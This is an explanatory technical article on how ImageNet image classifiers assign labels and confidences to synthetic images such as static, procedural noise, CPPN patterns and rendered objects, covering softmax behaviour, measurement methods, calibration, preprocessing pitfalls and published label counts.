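# How ImageNet classifiers label procedurally generated and rendered images

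## Background: a fixed list of labels and images that are not photographs

An ImageNet classifier is a neural network trained on about 1.3 million photographs to choose one of 1,000 labels for an image. The labels name animals, vehicles, foods, household objects and some kinds of scenery. Researchers also test these networks on images unlike the training photographs, such as random static, flat colour, computed patterns and computer renderings of objects in odd positions. The network assigns a label to every such image, sometimes with a probability above 99%. Interpreting these labels requires knowing how the network chooses them and how the images were made.

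### The photographs and the labels

ImageNet holds more than 14 million images. It follows WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms and arranges the groups from general to specific. The 1,000 labels belong to a subset used for an annual competition, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers assembled it. They searched Flickr and other image search engines for the name of each class, translated into several languages, and paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the right object. The version used since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and each image has exactly one label. The labels are fairly accurate, as a hand check of 1,500 test images found five errors.

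No class on the list contains another, so the list has 120 dog breeds but no general "dog" class. Classifiers therefore tend to label an image that looks vaguely like a dog as one of the breeds. Many other labels name things that fill the frame with a repeated pattern, such as honeycomb, chain mail, doormat and window screen. Spider webs and manhole covers took up more than half of the picture on average, so the organisers dropped them from a separate task that asked for boxes around objects. A computed pattern can resemble the photographs in such a class fairly closely without being designed to.

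### From pixels to probabilities

Most of the classic experiments on synthetic images used convolutional networks. The input is a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers under it by its learned weights and adds up the products, so a filter whose weights match a vertical edge produces a large number wherever there is one. The next layer applies its filters to those results, and after many layers a single unit can respond to a combination of features spread over much of the image. Newer classifiers called vision transformers cut the image into square patches and compare the patches with one another, but like convolutional networks they output a score for each label on the fixed list.

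The last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of the features, one for each label. These raw scores are the logits, and they can take any value, negative ones included. The softmax formula, as *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) sets it out, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}}$$

For ImageNet, $K$ is 1,000. Take instead a toy network with three labels (school bus, beagle, spider web) and logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The top-1 label, meaning the label with the largest probability, is school bus, and the confidence is 0.665. Other logits show how the formula behaves:

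| Logits (bus, beagle, web) | Probabilities |
| --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| −8, −9, −10 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 |
| 2, −3, −4 | 0.991, 0.007, 0.002 |

Subtracting ten from every logit leaves the confidences unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An image that scores poorly on all three labels can therefore get exactly the same confidence as one that scores well. The bus logit is 2 in both the first and last rows, but the confidence rises from 0.665 to 0.991 because the other two logits are lower. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) suspect that this happens with some images built to fool a classifier. Lowering the competing scores shrinks the softmax denominator, which raises the confidence just as increasing the chosen score would.

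### No label for "none of these"

A classifier's probabilities always sum to 1 over the 1,000 labels, so the largest is at least 0.001. The label with the largest probability is the top-1 label. Even random static therefore gets one. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of rocks labelled "baseball" and a fish from outside the list labelled "hammerhead".

This design is usually called the closed-world assumption. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes how the softmax layer divides the space of all possible inputs among a fixed number of classes, leaving no region for the unknown. Photographs occupy only a small part of that space, so almost all the images that a network would label "school bus" don't look like anything, and the training photographs did little to determine how the network labels them.

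Bendale and Boult argue against adding a 1,001st label for everything else, because nobody can collect examples of every possible unknown, only of the unknowns already thought of. Another option, discarding low-confidence answers, helps only if the classifier assigns low confidence to unfamiliar images.

### Images with no correct label, and familiar objects in unfamiliar form

Researchers call an image out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the training data. Formally, the training set is a sample from a joint distribution of images $X$ and labels $Y$, and new data are OOD when they come from a different joint distribution. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, distinguish label-altering from label-preserving shifts, more commonly called semantic and covariate shifts. In a semantic shift, the image shows something outside the list of classes. In a covariate shift, as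 *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it, the images change, so $P(X)$ differs, but the correct label for any given image, $P(Y|X)$, stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a bicycle shown to a system that has no bicycle class, and covariate shift with familiar categories photographed at night.

Synthetic images of static or abstract swirls normally have no correct label. A rendered school bus lying on its roof does, because "school bus" is on the list and people still recognise the bus upside down.

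Some papers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) only for images of unseen classes, while others also use it for unfamiliar images of known classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background, so an overturned bus is not OOD. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered such buses and call them OOD in *Strike (with) a Pose*. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still uses the wider sense, listing test sets of unseen classes alongside sets of known classes blurred, corrupted with noise or redrawn as sketches and paintings.

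The meaning of a wrong label depends on the kind of image. If a classifier labels an overturned school bus "fire truck", it has made an ordinary error. Counting such errors gives an accuracy, and a low accuracy is evidence that rotating the bus removes the features that the "school bus" logit depends on.

No label is correct for an image of static, so accuracy is meaningless there. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that a model should make no prediction on such an image, but a softmax layer always outputs probabilities for its fixed list of labels. Only high confidence can reasonably count as a failure. The chosen label still carries some information, because it scored highest of the 1,000, but the margin may be very small. A label of "doormat" doesn't mean that anything in the network treats static as a good example of a doormat.

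For patterns, the two situations are hard to tell apart. A collection of texture photographs that researchers often use as OOD data includes the categories "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", which match the ImageNet classes honeycomb and spider web. If a program draws a clean hexagonal grid and a classifier outputs "honeycomb", people can reasonably disagree about whether the label is wrong. Yang and colleagues raise the related difficulty that a network trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case "dog" is a sensible label for a cat.

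### How people make the images

*Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (Baradad, Wulff and colleagues, 2021) gathers a range of image generators and summarises the known statistics of photographs, which are a useful baseline. When a photograph is broken into waves of different spatial frequency $f$, the strength of the waves falls off roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ typically between 0.5 and 2. Broad changes in brightness are stronger than fine ones because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Filters that respond to local changes give values near zero over most of the photograph and large values in a few places, mainly at edges.

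**Independent pixel noise** has neither regularity. The program draws every pixel value separately from a uniform or bell-shaped distribution, so neighbouring pixels are unrelated and fine variation is as strong as coarse variation. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) matched the mean and variance of its noise to those of ImageNet, so its images had the overall brightness and contrast of photographs but not their arrangement of pixels.

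Flat colours and stripes vary less than photographs do. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled 17 sets of simple synthetic images, including all-black, all-white and all-grey images, single colours, stripes and smooth noise. Each set has 400 images in the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet pictures. Some of these images occur in practice, for instance when a camera fails or something covers the lens.

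**Perlin noise** is a standard method for generating smooth randomness, and film-makers have long used it to make natural-looking textures. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. The program lays a square lattice over the image and attaches an arrow of random direction to each lattice point. For each pixel, it measures how far the pixel lies from each of the four surrounding lattice points, along that point's arrow. It blends the four numbers using the curve $6t^5 - 15t^4 + 10t^3$, which is flat at both ends and so leaves no visible seams. It can then repeat the process on lattices with half the spacing, a quarter and so on, and add up the layers, called octaves. Passing the total through a sine wave turns soft, cloud-like patterns into sharp bands. Neighbouring pixels resemble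 each other, as they do in a photograph, but the image contains no objects and no surface hides another.

Another method imposes a photograph-like spectrum on random noise. The "dead leaves" model gets a similar spectrum by dropping random circles, squares and triangles on a canvas until they cover it, and its images also have sharp edges.

**Fractals** repeat a shape at smaller and smaller scales. **Shader programs** are short pieces of code that compute the colour of each pixel on a graphics processor. In *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning* (2022), Baradad, Chen and colleagues collected about 21,000 shader programs for training networks, after discarding duplicates and programs whose output never changes. Of these, 1,089 came from Twitter and the rest from the website Shadertoy. Most of the programs draw moving pictures, so sampling an image means picking a program and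 a moment in time. The images vary widely in shape and texture, and usually contain no nameable object.

**CPPN patterns** come from a compositional pattern-producing network, a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates $(x, y)$ and outputs its colour. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used networks built from sine, sigmoid, Gaussian and linear functions. A Gaussian of $x$ has the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, so it makes the image symmetrical, and a sine of $y$ makes it repeat from top to bottom. Composing such functions gives designs with more exact symmetry and repetition than photographs normally have, although some look like real objects.

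**Rendered 3D scenes** are the closest to photographs. Alcorn and colleagues describe a renderer as a function of five inputs: the mesh (a surface made of triangles), the image texture wrapped around the mesh, the background, the camera and the lighting. They bought about 100 commercial 3D models and kept the 30 best, each for a different ImageNet class. Because the renders lack some of the detail of real scenes, and most experiments placed the object on a plain background, they first confirmed that a classifier could label ordinary views of these objects about as well as it labels photographs. Otherwise, a wrong label on an odd view might only reflect poor rendering.

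### Sampled and optimised images

Any of these generators can serve in two ways. A researcher can draw images from it without consulting the classifier under test, as with the matched Gaussian noise. These are sampled images. Or the researcher can search for images to which the classifier gives a particular label. These are optimised images. Alcorn and colleagues write the search for a misleading pose as

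$$\mathbf{w}^{*} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{w}} f_t(R(\mathbf{w}))$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ holds six numbers for the position and rotation of the object, $R$ renders the image and $f_t$ is the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen wrong label $t$. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same kind of search over CPPN patterns and over raw pixels.

Results from random sampling and from searching are easy to confuse. Suppose one image in 10,000 from a generator gets a confidence above 0.9. An experimenter who samples 1,000 images will find no such image about nine times in ten, and will then report that confidence is low. Someone who tries a million images and keeps those with the highest confidence will find about a hundred, and will report that high-confidence images are easy to produce. Both reports are correct, because a sample estimates how often such images occur, while a search shows that they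 can occur. A search that follows the classifier's gradients can also reach images that random sampling would practically never produce.

Some data sets contain unaltered images that were selected by how a network responded to them. ImageNet-O, a set of photographs meant to show none of the 1,000 classes, contains images selected because one particular network gave them high confidence. That network's average confidence on them is therefore a poor estimate of its confidence on unfamiliar photographs in general. Even when images are sampled without such selection, the results apply only to the generator that produced them. For example, poses drawn uniformly at random include a great many overturned buses, which are rare on real roads.

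### Why not just use unusual photographs?

Researchers test classifiers on rendered images partly because they can change one thing at a time, such as turning a bus by ten degrees. In photographs, the object's pose, the light and the background all vary together. Alcorn and colleagues set the background of their main experiments to the average colour of ImageNet images, because classifiers can sometimes get the label from the background alone.

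The other reason is that photographs collected as "unfamiliar" often show objects from the 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several popular out-of-distribution test sets and found such objects in 59.5% of the clear cases from one set of places and 57.0% from one set of species. The set of places even had a category of hayfields, although "hay" is an ImageNet label, so a classifier that correctly identifies the hay is penalized for overconfidence. A plain grey rectangle contains none of the labelled objects and is unlikely to have been among the training photographs. It is harder to rule out synthetic images from the training data of recent classifiers that train first on hundreds of millions of web images, which probably include many renderings and computer art.

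## How label choice and confidence are measured

In most studies of synthetic images, a researcher generates a set of images, converts each to the input format of a trained network, runs the network and records the label and its probability. Studies differ in what they calculate from these records. Some measures describe which labels the network assigns and others describe how large the probabilities are, and the two kinds can lead to opposite conclusions.

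### From image file to recorded label

Hoak and McDaniel (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Explorations in Texture Learning*. They used the Describable Textures Dataset (Textures), which has 5,640 photographs in 47 categories such as "striped" and "bubbly". They resized each image to 256 by 256 pixels and kept the central 224 by 224. This crop discards almost a quarter of the picture, which hardly matters for an even texture but can cut off part of a pattern. They then normalised the colours using the mean and standard deviation of the ImageNet training images. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, turned the result into 1,000 probabilities.

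Some studies use only some of the 1,000 labels. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested both people and networks in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*. People had 1.5 seconds to answer, so the researchers grouped some of the ImageNet labels into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, bottle and car. They ignored all other labels and recorded the category of the network's highest-scoring remaining label. For an unfamiliar image, that label may have ranked well down the full list. The categories also differ in size, and so many labels are dog breeds that choosing a remaining label at random would give "dog" far more often than "bottle".

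### Measures of confidence

In symbols, the confidence for an image $x$ is

$$c(x) = \max_{k} p_k(x)$$

For a set of $N$ images, researchers report either the average confidence or the share of images at or above some threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x_i) \qquad\qquad S_\tau = \frac{\#\{i : c(x_i) \ge \tau\}}{N}$$

Average confidence doesn't show how confidence varies across images. The average is 0.5 if every image has a confidence of 0.5, or if half the images are at 0.99 and half at 0.01. The share of images above 0.9 is zero in the first case and one half in the second.

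A threshold based on a network's confidence on photographs is more meaningful than an arbitrary one such as 0.9 or 0.99. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that two quite different networks each labeled 95% of normal ImageNet images with a confidence of at least 0.38. A confidence of 0.4 on a synthetic image is therefore within the normal range for photographs.

### Measures of how labels are spread

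The label histogram counts how many images receive each label. If $n_k$ images receive label $k$, its share is $f_k = n_k/N$, and the number of distinct labels used is the number of classes with $n_k > 0$. Response entropy summarises the histogram in bits:

$$H = -\sum_{k} f_k \log_2 f_k$$

Unused labels add nothing to the sum. The entropy is 0 when every image gets the same label and reaches its maximum when all labels are equally common. That maximum is 4 bits for the 16 categories of Geirhos and colleagues and about 9.97 bits for 1,000 classes.

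Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 images "doormat" and gives each of the other 100 a different label. It has used 101 distinct labels, but the response entropy is only 1.13 bits because most of the images received the same label.

The number of distinct labels and the entropy of their distribution both depend on sample size. If each image received one of the 1,000 labels uniformly at random, a set of 1,000 images would on average contain only about 632 distinct labels and have an entropy of about 9.1 bits. Classes that receive no images are therefore informative only in large samples. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) used a million noise images, and many classes still received none.

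Texture-object association is the same kind of count, restricted to one texture. For texture $t$ and label $k$, it is

$$A(t,k) = \frac{\text{images of texture } t \text{ with top-1 label } k}{\text{images of texture } t}$$

Hoak and McDaniel obtained 0.731 for honeycombed textures and the label "honeycomb", meaning that 73.1% of those images had "honeycomb" as their top-1 label. This figure does not measure the probability the network gave that label on any individual image.

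### One tall bar, almost no confidence

Imagine a network that responds to every image of static with the same logits: 1 for "doormat" and 0 for the other 999 labels. The probability of "doormat" is

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 999e^{0}} = \frac{e}{e+999} \approx 0.0027$$

or about 0.27%. Each of the other labels gets about 0.10%. "Doormat" nevertheless wins every time, so the histogram has a single bar and the response entropy is 0 bits. The probabilities for any one image are almost perfectly even. Applying the entropy formula to them, instead of to the label counts, gives 9.964 bits out of a possible 9.966.

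A wider gap between the winning logit and the rest changes the confidence enormously and the histogram not at all:

| Lead of the top logit over the other 999 | Confidence | Response entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0 bits |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0 bits |
| 6.9 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 9.1 | 90% | 0 bits |
| 11.5 | 99% | 0 bits |

Response entropy and confidence can also both be high. A set of 1,000 fooling images, each built to score 99% for a different class, has the maximum response entropy. A statement like "the network labels most noise as doormat" doesn't indicate how confident those predictions are, so a study needs to report both the label distribution and the confidence.

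### Agreement between two networks

If two networks both label most noise "doormat", the match may come from similar learned features. It may also be a coincidence between two networks that each give that label to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, write it as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}, \qquad p_{exp} = \sum_{y} P_1(y)\,P_2(y)$$

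where $p_{obs}$ is the share of images on which the labels match, and $P_1(y)$ and $P_2(y)$ are the frequencies with which the two networks use label $y$. Suppose each network labels 90% of the images "doormat" and scatters the rest thinly over the other classes. Chance alone would then produce a match on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images. If the labels actually match on 85%, kappa is 0.04/0.19, or about 0.21.

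If the second network copies the first one's label with probability $c$ and otherwise draws a label at random with the same frequencies, their labels match on a share $c + (1-c)\,p_{exp}$ of the images. Substituting this for $p_{obs}$ gives $\kappa = c$, so the two networks in the example agree as much as if one had copied 21% of its labels from the other.

Kappa fails on very concentrated histograms. If one network gives every image the same label, observed and expected agreement are equal and kappa is 0, whatever the other network does. If both networks give every image that same label, the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. Klein and colleagues recommend resampling the images with replacement many times, recalculating kappa each time and reporting the middle 95% of the values. In their simulations, that range was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images.

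Those simulations concerned error consistency, a version of kappa introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) that compares only whether each answer is right or wrong. That suits rendered objects, but on static every answer is wrong and the measure is undefined. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) instead calculates kappa on the labels that two networks gave to the images they both got wrong. The paper compares this to two students repeatedly choosing the same wrong option in an exam, which suggests a shared misunderstanding. On images with no correct label, this "misclassification agreement" is the same as the ordinary kappa above.

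Comparing which images networks and people mislabel can give a different result from comparing the wrong labels they choose. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with people on distorted photographs. Under mild distortion, the wrong labels of several networks matched people's nearly as well as people's matched each other's. The networks agreed less closely with people on which images they got wrong.

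### Calibration on photographs

A network is calibrated if its confidence equals its chance of being right. Of all the images that it labels with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should really have that label. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the top-1 label, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the images into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of the bin:

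$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, warn that the result depends on how the bins are drawn and is sensitive to small test sets.

The standard way to correct confidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant $T$ chosen on held-out photographs. The logits keep their order, so the top-1 labels and the histogram stay the same, but the confidence can change a lot. In the last row of the table above, a $T$ of 2 halves the lead from 11.5 to 5.75 and cuts the confidence from 99% to 24%. Comparing two networks' confidence on synthetic images is therefore risky without knowing whether either one uses temperature scaling.

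Calibration on photographs is an average over those photographs, so a good result guarantees very little about calibration on other images. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that older ImageNet networks tend to be overconfident on ordinary photographs and newer ones underconfident. ConvNeXt, a newer network, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. Under heavier image corruption, the newer networks' ECE fell without recalibration, because their accuracy dropped towards their low confidence. For EVA, another newer network, a temperature fitted on clean photographs raised the ECE by 0.034 under the heaviest corruption.

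*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) above 55% for uncalibrated networks on drawings of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it helps to include a few unrelated images (theirs came from Textures) when fitting the calibration correction, though this often worsens calibration on ordinary images.

Unlike corrupted photographs and drawings, static has no correct label, so every answer counts as wrong. Accuracy is then zero in every confidence bin, and the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the average confidence. Perfect calibration would require a confidence of 0, which a softmax layer cannot give.

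### Preprocessing, near-ties and selection

Resizing deserves more attention for synthetic images than it usually gets, because the method can change how much noise reaches the network. When static at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is shrunk to 256 by 256, averaging each block of 16 independent pixels cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter, leaving only faint grain. Keeping one pixel from each block leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the network receives full-strength static.

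Resizing methods with the same name also differ between software packages. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) resized a synthetic image of 6 by 6 pixels with two common packages, Pillow and OpenCV. Under bicubic interpolation, which estimates each new pixel from a smooth curve through its neighbours, the colour gradients in the two outputs ran in opposite directions. The effect on photographs is smaller, but the paper finds it large enough to cause wrong predictions. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) shrank the same portrait with three packages and found that the results produced different internal activations in the Inception-V3 network. In *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, Shocher (2026) reduced 50 image crops from 2,047 pixels to 255 either directly or in several steps, and with standard libraries this choice changed some top-1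 labels.

ImageNet accuracy fell by up to 9.97% across the mismatches that *SysNoise* (2023) tested, which included image decoding, resizing, colour conversion and numerical precision.

File format, brightness limits and image size can also affect results. Geirhos and colleagues saved their test images both as JPEG, which discards some detail, and as PNG, which does not. The format made hardly any difference for noisy images, but VGG-16 was on average 8.82 percentage points more accurate on low-contrast images with PNG than with JPEG. Their strongest noise pushed 44.4% of pixels beyond the permitted brightness range, and clipping those pixels to black or white changed the spectrum of the noise. To save computation, *White Noise Analysis* fed images of 32 by 32 pixels to networks trained on images of 224 by 224, so its empty classes may partly result from the smaller size.

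Small changes, such as using a different resizing function, are most likely to alter the top-1 label when two labels are nearly tied. If "doormat" has a probability of 0.031 and "window screen" 0.030, such a change may swap their order. The histogram of top-1 labels then counts the image as "window screen" without showing how close the two labels were. Recording the top five labels and the gap between the first two would reveal these near-ties.

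Label counts can also be close. For "meshed" textures, Hoak and McDaniel found associations of 0.148 with "chainlink fence", 0.140 with "honeycomb" and 0.137 with "window screen". Each texture has about 120 images, so a difference of one or two images separates first place from third. On ResNet152, a deeper network, "window screen" came first and "chainlink fence" third.

The same paper's main table lists the ten textures with the strongest associations, from 0.731 down to 0.247. The appendix lists all 47. Their median top association is only 0.153, and the weakest, for "smeared", is 0.057. Someone who read only the main table would probably overestimate how consistently a texture leads to one label.

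### When the "wrong" label is right

An error count is accurate only if the labels counted as errors are wrong. The audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects that have an ImageNet label in 59.5% of the clear cases from Places, a collection of scenes, in 25.6% of those from Textures, and in only 2.5% of those from a set of plant photographs.

Some of the overlap comes from the categories themselves, as with "honeycombed". An earlier group had removed four such categories from Textures, but about 20% of the remaining images still showed a labelled class. Most of these images happened to contain an object from a labelled class, even though their texture category didn't correspond to one.

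As with the hayfields in Places, correct recognition then counts as a mistake. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer confidently labelled a roadside pole, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing with high confidence, which was scored as correct. The researchers therefore individually checked all 5,879 images in NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), their own test set of unfamiliar photographs.

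In their work on texture-object associations, Hoak and McDaniel found that 38.1% of "striped" images received the label "zebra", but Bitterwolf and colleagues note that images in this category often show actual zebras. The 38.1% therefore includes both correctly recognized animals and responses to stripes alone. Separating the two would require removing the zebras or drawing the stripes with a program.

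## Labels given to noise, flat colour and simple shapes

Some of the "striped" photographs contain zebras, so a network that labels them "zebra" may be correctly recognising the animal. Random static, flat colours and plain geometric shapes contain no real objects, so their labels cannot be explained this way. Researchers have recorded far fewer labels for flat colours and shapes than for noise.

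### Static on four networks

*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* gives the most complete label counts. The researchers ran four pretrained convolutional networks on 1,000 images of Gaussian noise with ImageNet's mean and variance. Each network gave most of the images a single label, which differed from network to network. The entropies in the last column are calculated from the published shares.

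| Network | Labels given to the noise images | Response entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BN-Inception | 99.3% chain mail, 0.3% prayer rug, 0.2% each for doormat and chain | 0.07 bits |
| VGG16 | 98.9% doormat, 1.0% sandbar, 0.1% dishrag | 0.09 bits |
| DenseNet121 | 93.6% prayer rug, 6.0% chain mail, 0.4% nematode | 0.36 bits |
| ResNet50 | 78.8% window screen, 13.7% jean, 3.8% tennis ball, 2.8% armadillo, 0.8% golf ball, 0.1% goose | 1.05 bits |

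For ResNet50, the six labels contribute

$$0.271 + 0.393 + 0.179 + 0.144 + 0.056 + 0.010 \approx 1.05 \text{ bits}$$

An even split between two labels would give exactly 1 bit of entropy, and an even spread over all 1,000 labels would give 9.97. So even the least concentrated of the four networks produces labels roughly as varied as an even split between two. Guessing "window screen" for every new noise image would match ResNet50's label about four times in five.

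The low entropy mostly reflects how alike the images are. Two images of static differ in almost every pixel, but any feature averaged over the whole image is nearly the same in both. A filter for fine vertical edges, for example, responds about as often in one image as in the next, and ResNet50 averages its features over the image before it computes the logits. All 1,000 images therefore produce similar values at the last layer and tend to get the same label. It is harder to explain why that label is "doormat" in one network and "chain mail" in another.

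The four networks mostly give the noise images different labels. BN-Inception and DenseNet121 both use "chain mail" and "prayer rug", but in such different proportions that their labels could match on at most 6.3% of the images. ResNet50 shares no label with the other three. A thousand images are enough to estimate these shares well, and a repeat would probably move ResNet50's 78.8% by two or three points. But the experiment covers only one trained copy of each network and one strength of noise, so it can't show whether a VGG16 trained from different random starting weights would also favour "doormat".

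### How much probability the winning label gets

The best evidence on confidence is a small test in *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018), which ran Inception-v4, a later relative of BN-Inception, on 100 images of random noise. The label with the highest average probability was "kite", at 0.0836, followed by "envelope" at 0.0314. The top five labels together averaged 0.196.

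A probability of 0.0836 is 84 times what an even split across the classes would give, but far below 0.38. In the networks Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, 95% of ordinary photographs received a confidence of at least 0.38. This suggests that one label can be clearly the most likely for static even when the network's confidence in it is low.

The paper reports a "standard error" of 0.028 for the average "kite" probability of 0.0836, but this figure is probably the standard deviation between the 100 images. If so, the probability of "kite" was somewhere near 8% for nearly all of them. A true standard error of 0.028 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.28, which is roughly the largest possible with that average. About eight images would have to be labelled "kite" with near certainty, and the probability of "kite" would have to be almost zero for the rest.

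The same network gave much higher probabilities to abstract images with more structure. Hechtlinger and colleagues also tested it on 11 Jackson Pollock paintings, and for seven of them it gave a probability above 0.5 to "coil", "ant", "poncho", "spider web" or "rapeseed".

### Photographs that disappear into noise

In 2017 Geirhos and colleagues found a similar collapse when they started with photographs and added noise. They converted the photographs to greyscale, cut the contrast to 30% and added uniform noise to each pixel at increasing strengths. They tested three networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, alongside five people.

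A noise width of 0.1, meaning that each pixel moves up or down by at most a tenth of the brightness range, already did great damage:

| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at width 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |

When noise with a width of 0.35 is added to a photograph, the noise spans 70% of the brightness range and the photograph only 30%. People still named about 46% of the objects correctly. The networks' accuracy fell to chance (6.25% with 16 categories), and each network put most of the images in a single category. AlexNet labelled 92.3% of the images "bottle" and GoogLeNet 85.7%, while VGG-16 labelled 62.5% "dog". At widths of 0.6 and above, the response entropy of AlexNet and GoogLeNet was close to 0 bits, while people still spread their guesses over the categories.

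"Bottle" was one of only 16 categories that counted as answers. Chain mail, doormats, prayer rugs and window screens were not among them, so "bottle" can't be compared directly with labels such as "chain mail" or "doormat". GoogLeNet's highest logit may well have been for one of these excluded labels.

Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that the networks fell back on the label frequencies in their training data, but did not find it. Doing so would be the best strategy, on average, for a network that could extract nothing from an image. VGG-16's "dog" fits this pattern loosely, since so many ImageNet labels are dog breeds, but "bottle" doesn't. The most frequent label also differed between networks, and usually between kinds of distortion within one network. The researchers guess that the networks may process noise as part of the object's surface, whereas people see it as a layer in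 front of the object, but their experiment does not test this.

### A million small noise images

*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* uses a method from research on human vision. The experimenter shows an observer many noise images, groups them by the observer's answer, and averages each group. Averaging keeps what the images in a group have in common and cancels out the rest. The result is a "classification image", a rough template of what pushes the observer towards that answer.

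The method works well on handwritten digits. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of such digits, and gave it a million images of white noise. It labelled most of them "8". But when the researchers averaged the noise images that shared a label, the averages for 0 to 7 looked recognisably like those digits. They then used all ten averages as templates, giving each real test digit the label of the template it matched best, and got 25.8% right, where chance is 10%. The labels on noise are therefore not arbitrary, since a noise image with slightly more ink where a 3 has ink is slightly more likely to be labelled "3".

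Much less of this carries over to ImageNet. The researchers built the images for the ImageNet test from Gabor wavelets, small striped patches that fade out at the edges, rather than from the white noise in the paper's title. They drew the mixing weights so that the images contained faint structure like that of small photographs. When the averages from ResNet152 were used as templates to classify 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they were right 0.18% of the time, or on about 90 photographs, where chance would give 50.

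ResNet152 never assigned 564 of the 1,000 labels, according to the paper's results table, though the text says almost half. ResNet101 left 539 labels unused, VGG-19 left 994, and DenseNet201 left 998. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet, a very small network, each left 999 unused, so each gave a million different images the same label.

A million images would have given each class about a thousand if the labels had been spread anywhere near evenly, so sample size can't be the main reason some classes were never reached, although the researchers suspect that a million was too few. The images' small size is a more serious concern. A ResNet shrinks an image's width 32-fold before its final averaging step, which leaves 49 positions to average over for a full-size image but only one for a 32 by 32 image. Without averaging, individual noise images should differ more at the last layer, which may be why ResNet152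 used 436 labels here when ResNet50 used six on full-size static. This can't be the full explanation, because GoogLeNet shrinks images by the same factor and used only one label.

### Near-grey images and black squares

No one appears to have published a count of the labels that ImageNet classifiers give to all-black, all-white or single-colour images, or to one circle or square on a blank background. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled sets of blank images, but used them to test detectors. Such a count would take little computing time, since processing a million small images took about two minutes on one graphics processor in the white-noise study.

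The closest test to a flat grey image is another experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, who lowered the contrast of photographs without adding noise. At 1% contrast, every pixel lies between 0.495 and 0.505 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), so the picture uses only three or four of the 256 grey levels. Most people would take such an image to be blank. AlexNet and GoogLeNet performed at chance on these images, but VGG-16 still got 17.5% right. As the contrast fell, all three networks assigned more and more of the images to the same few categories, as they had with noise.

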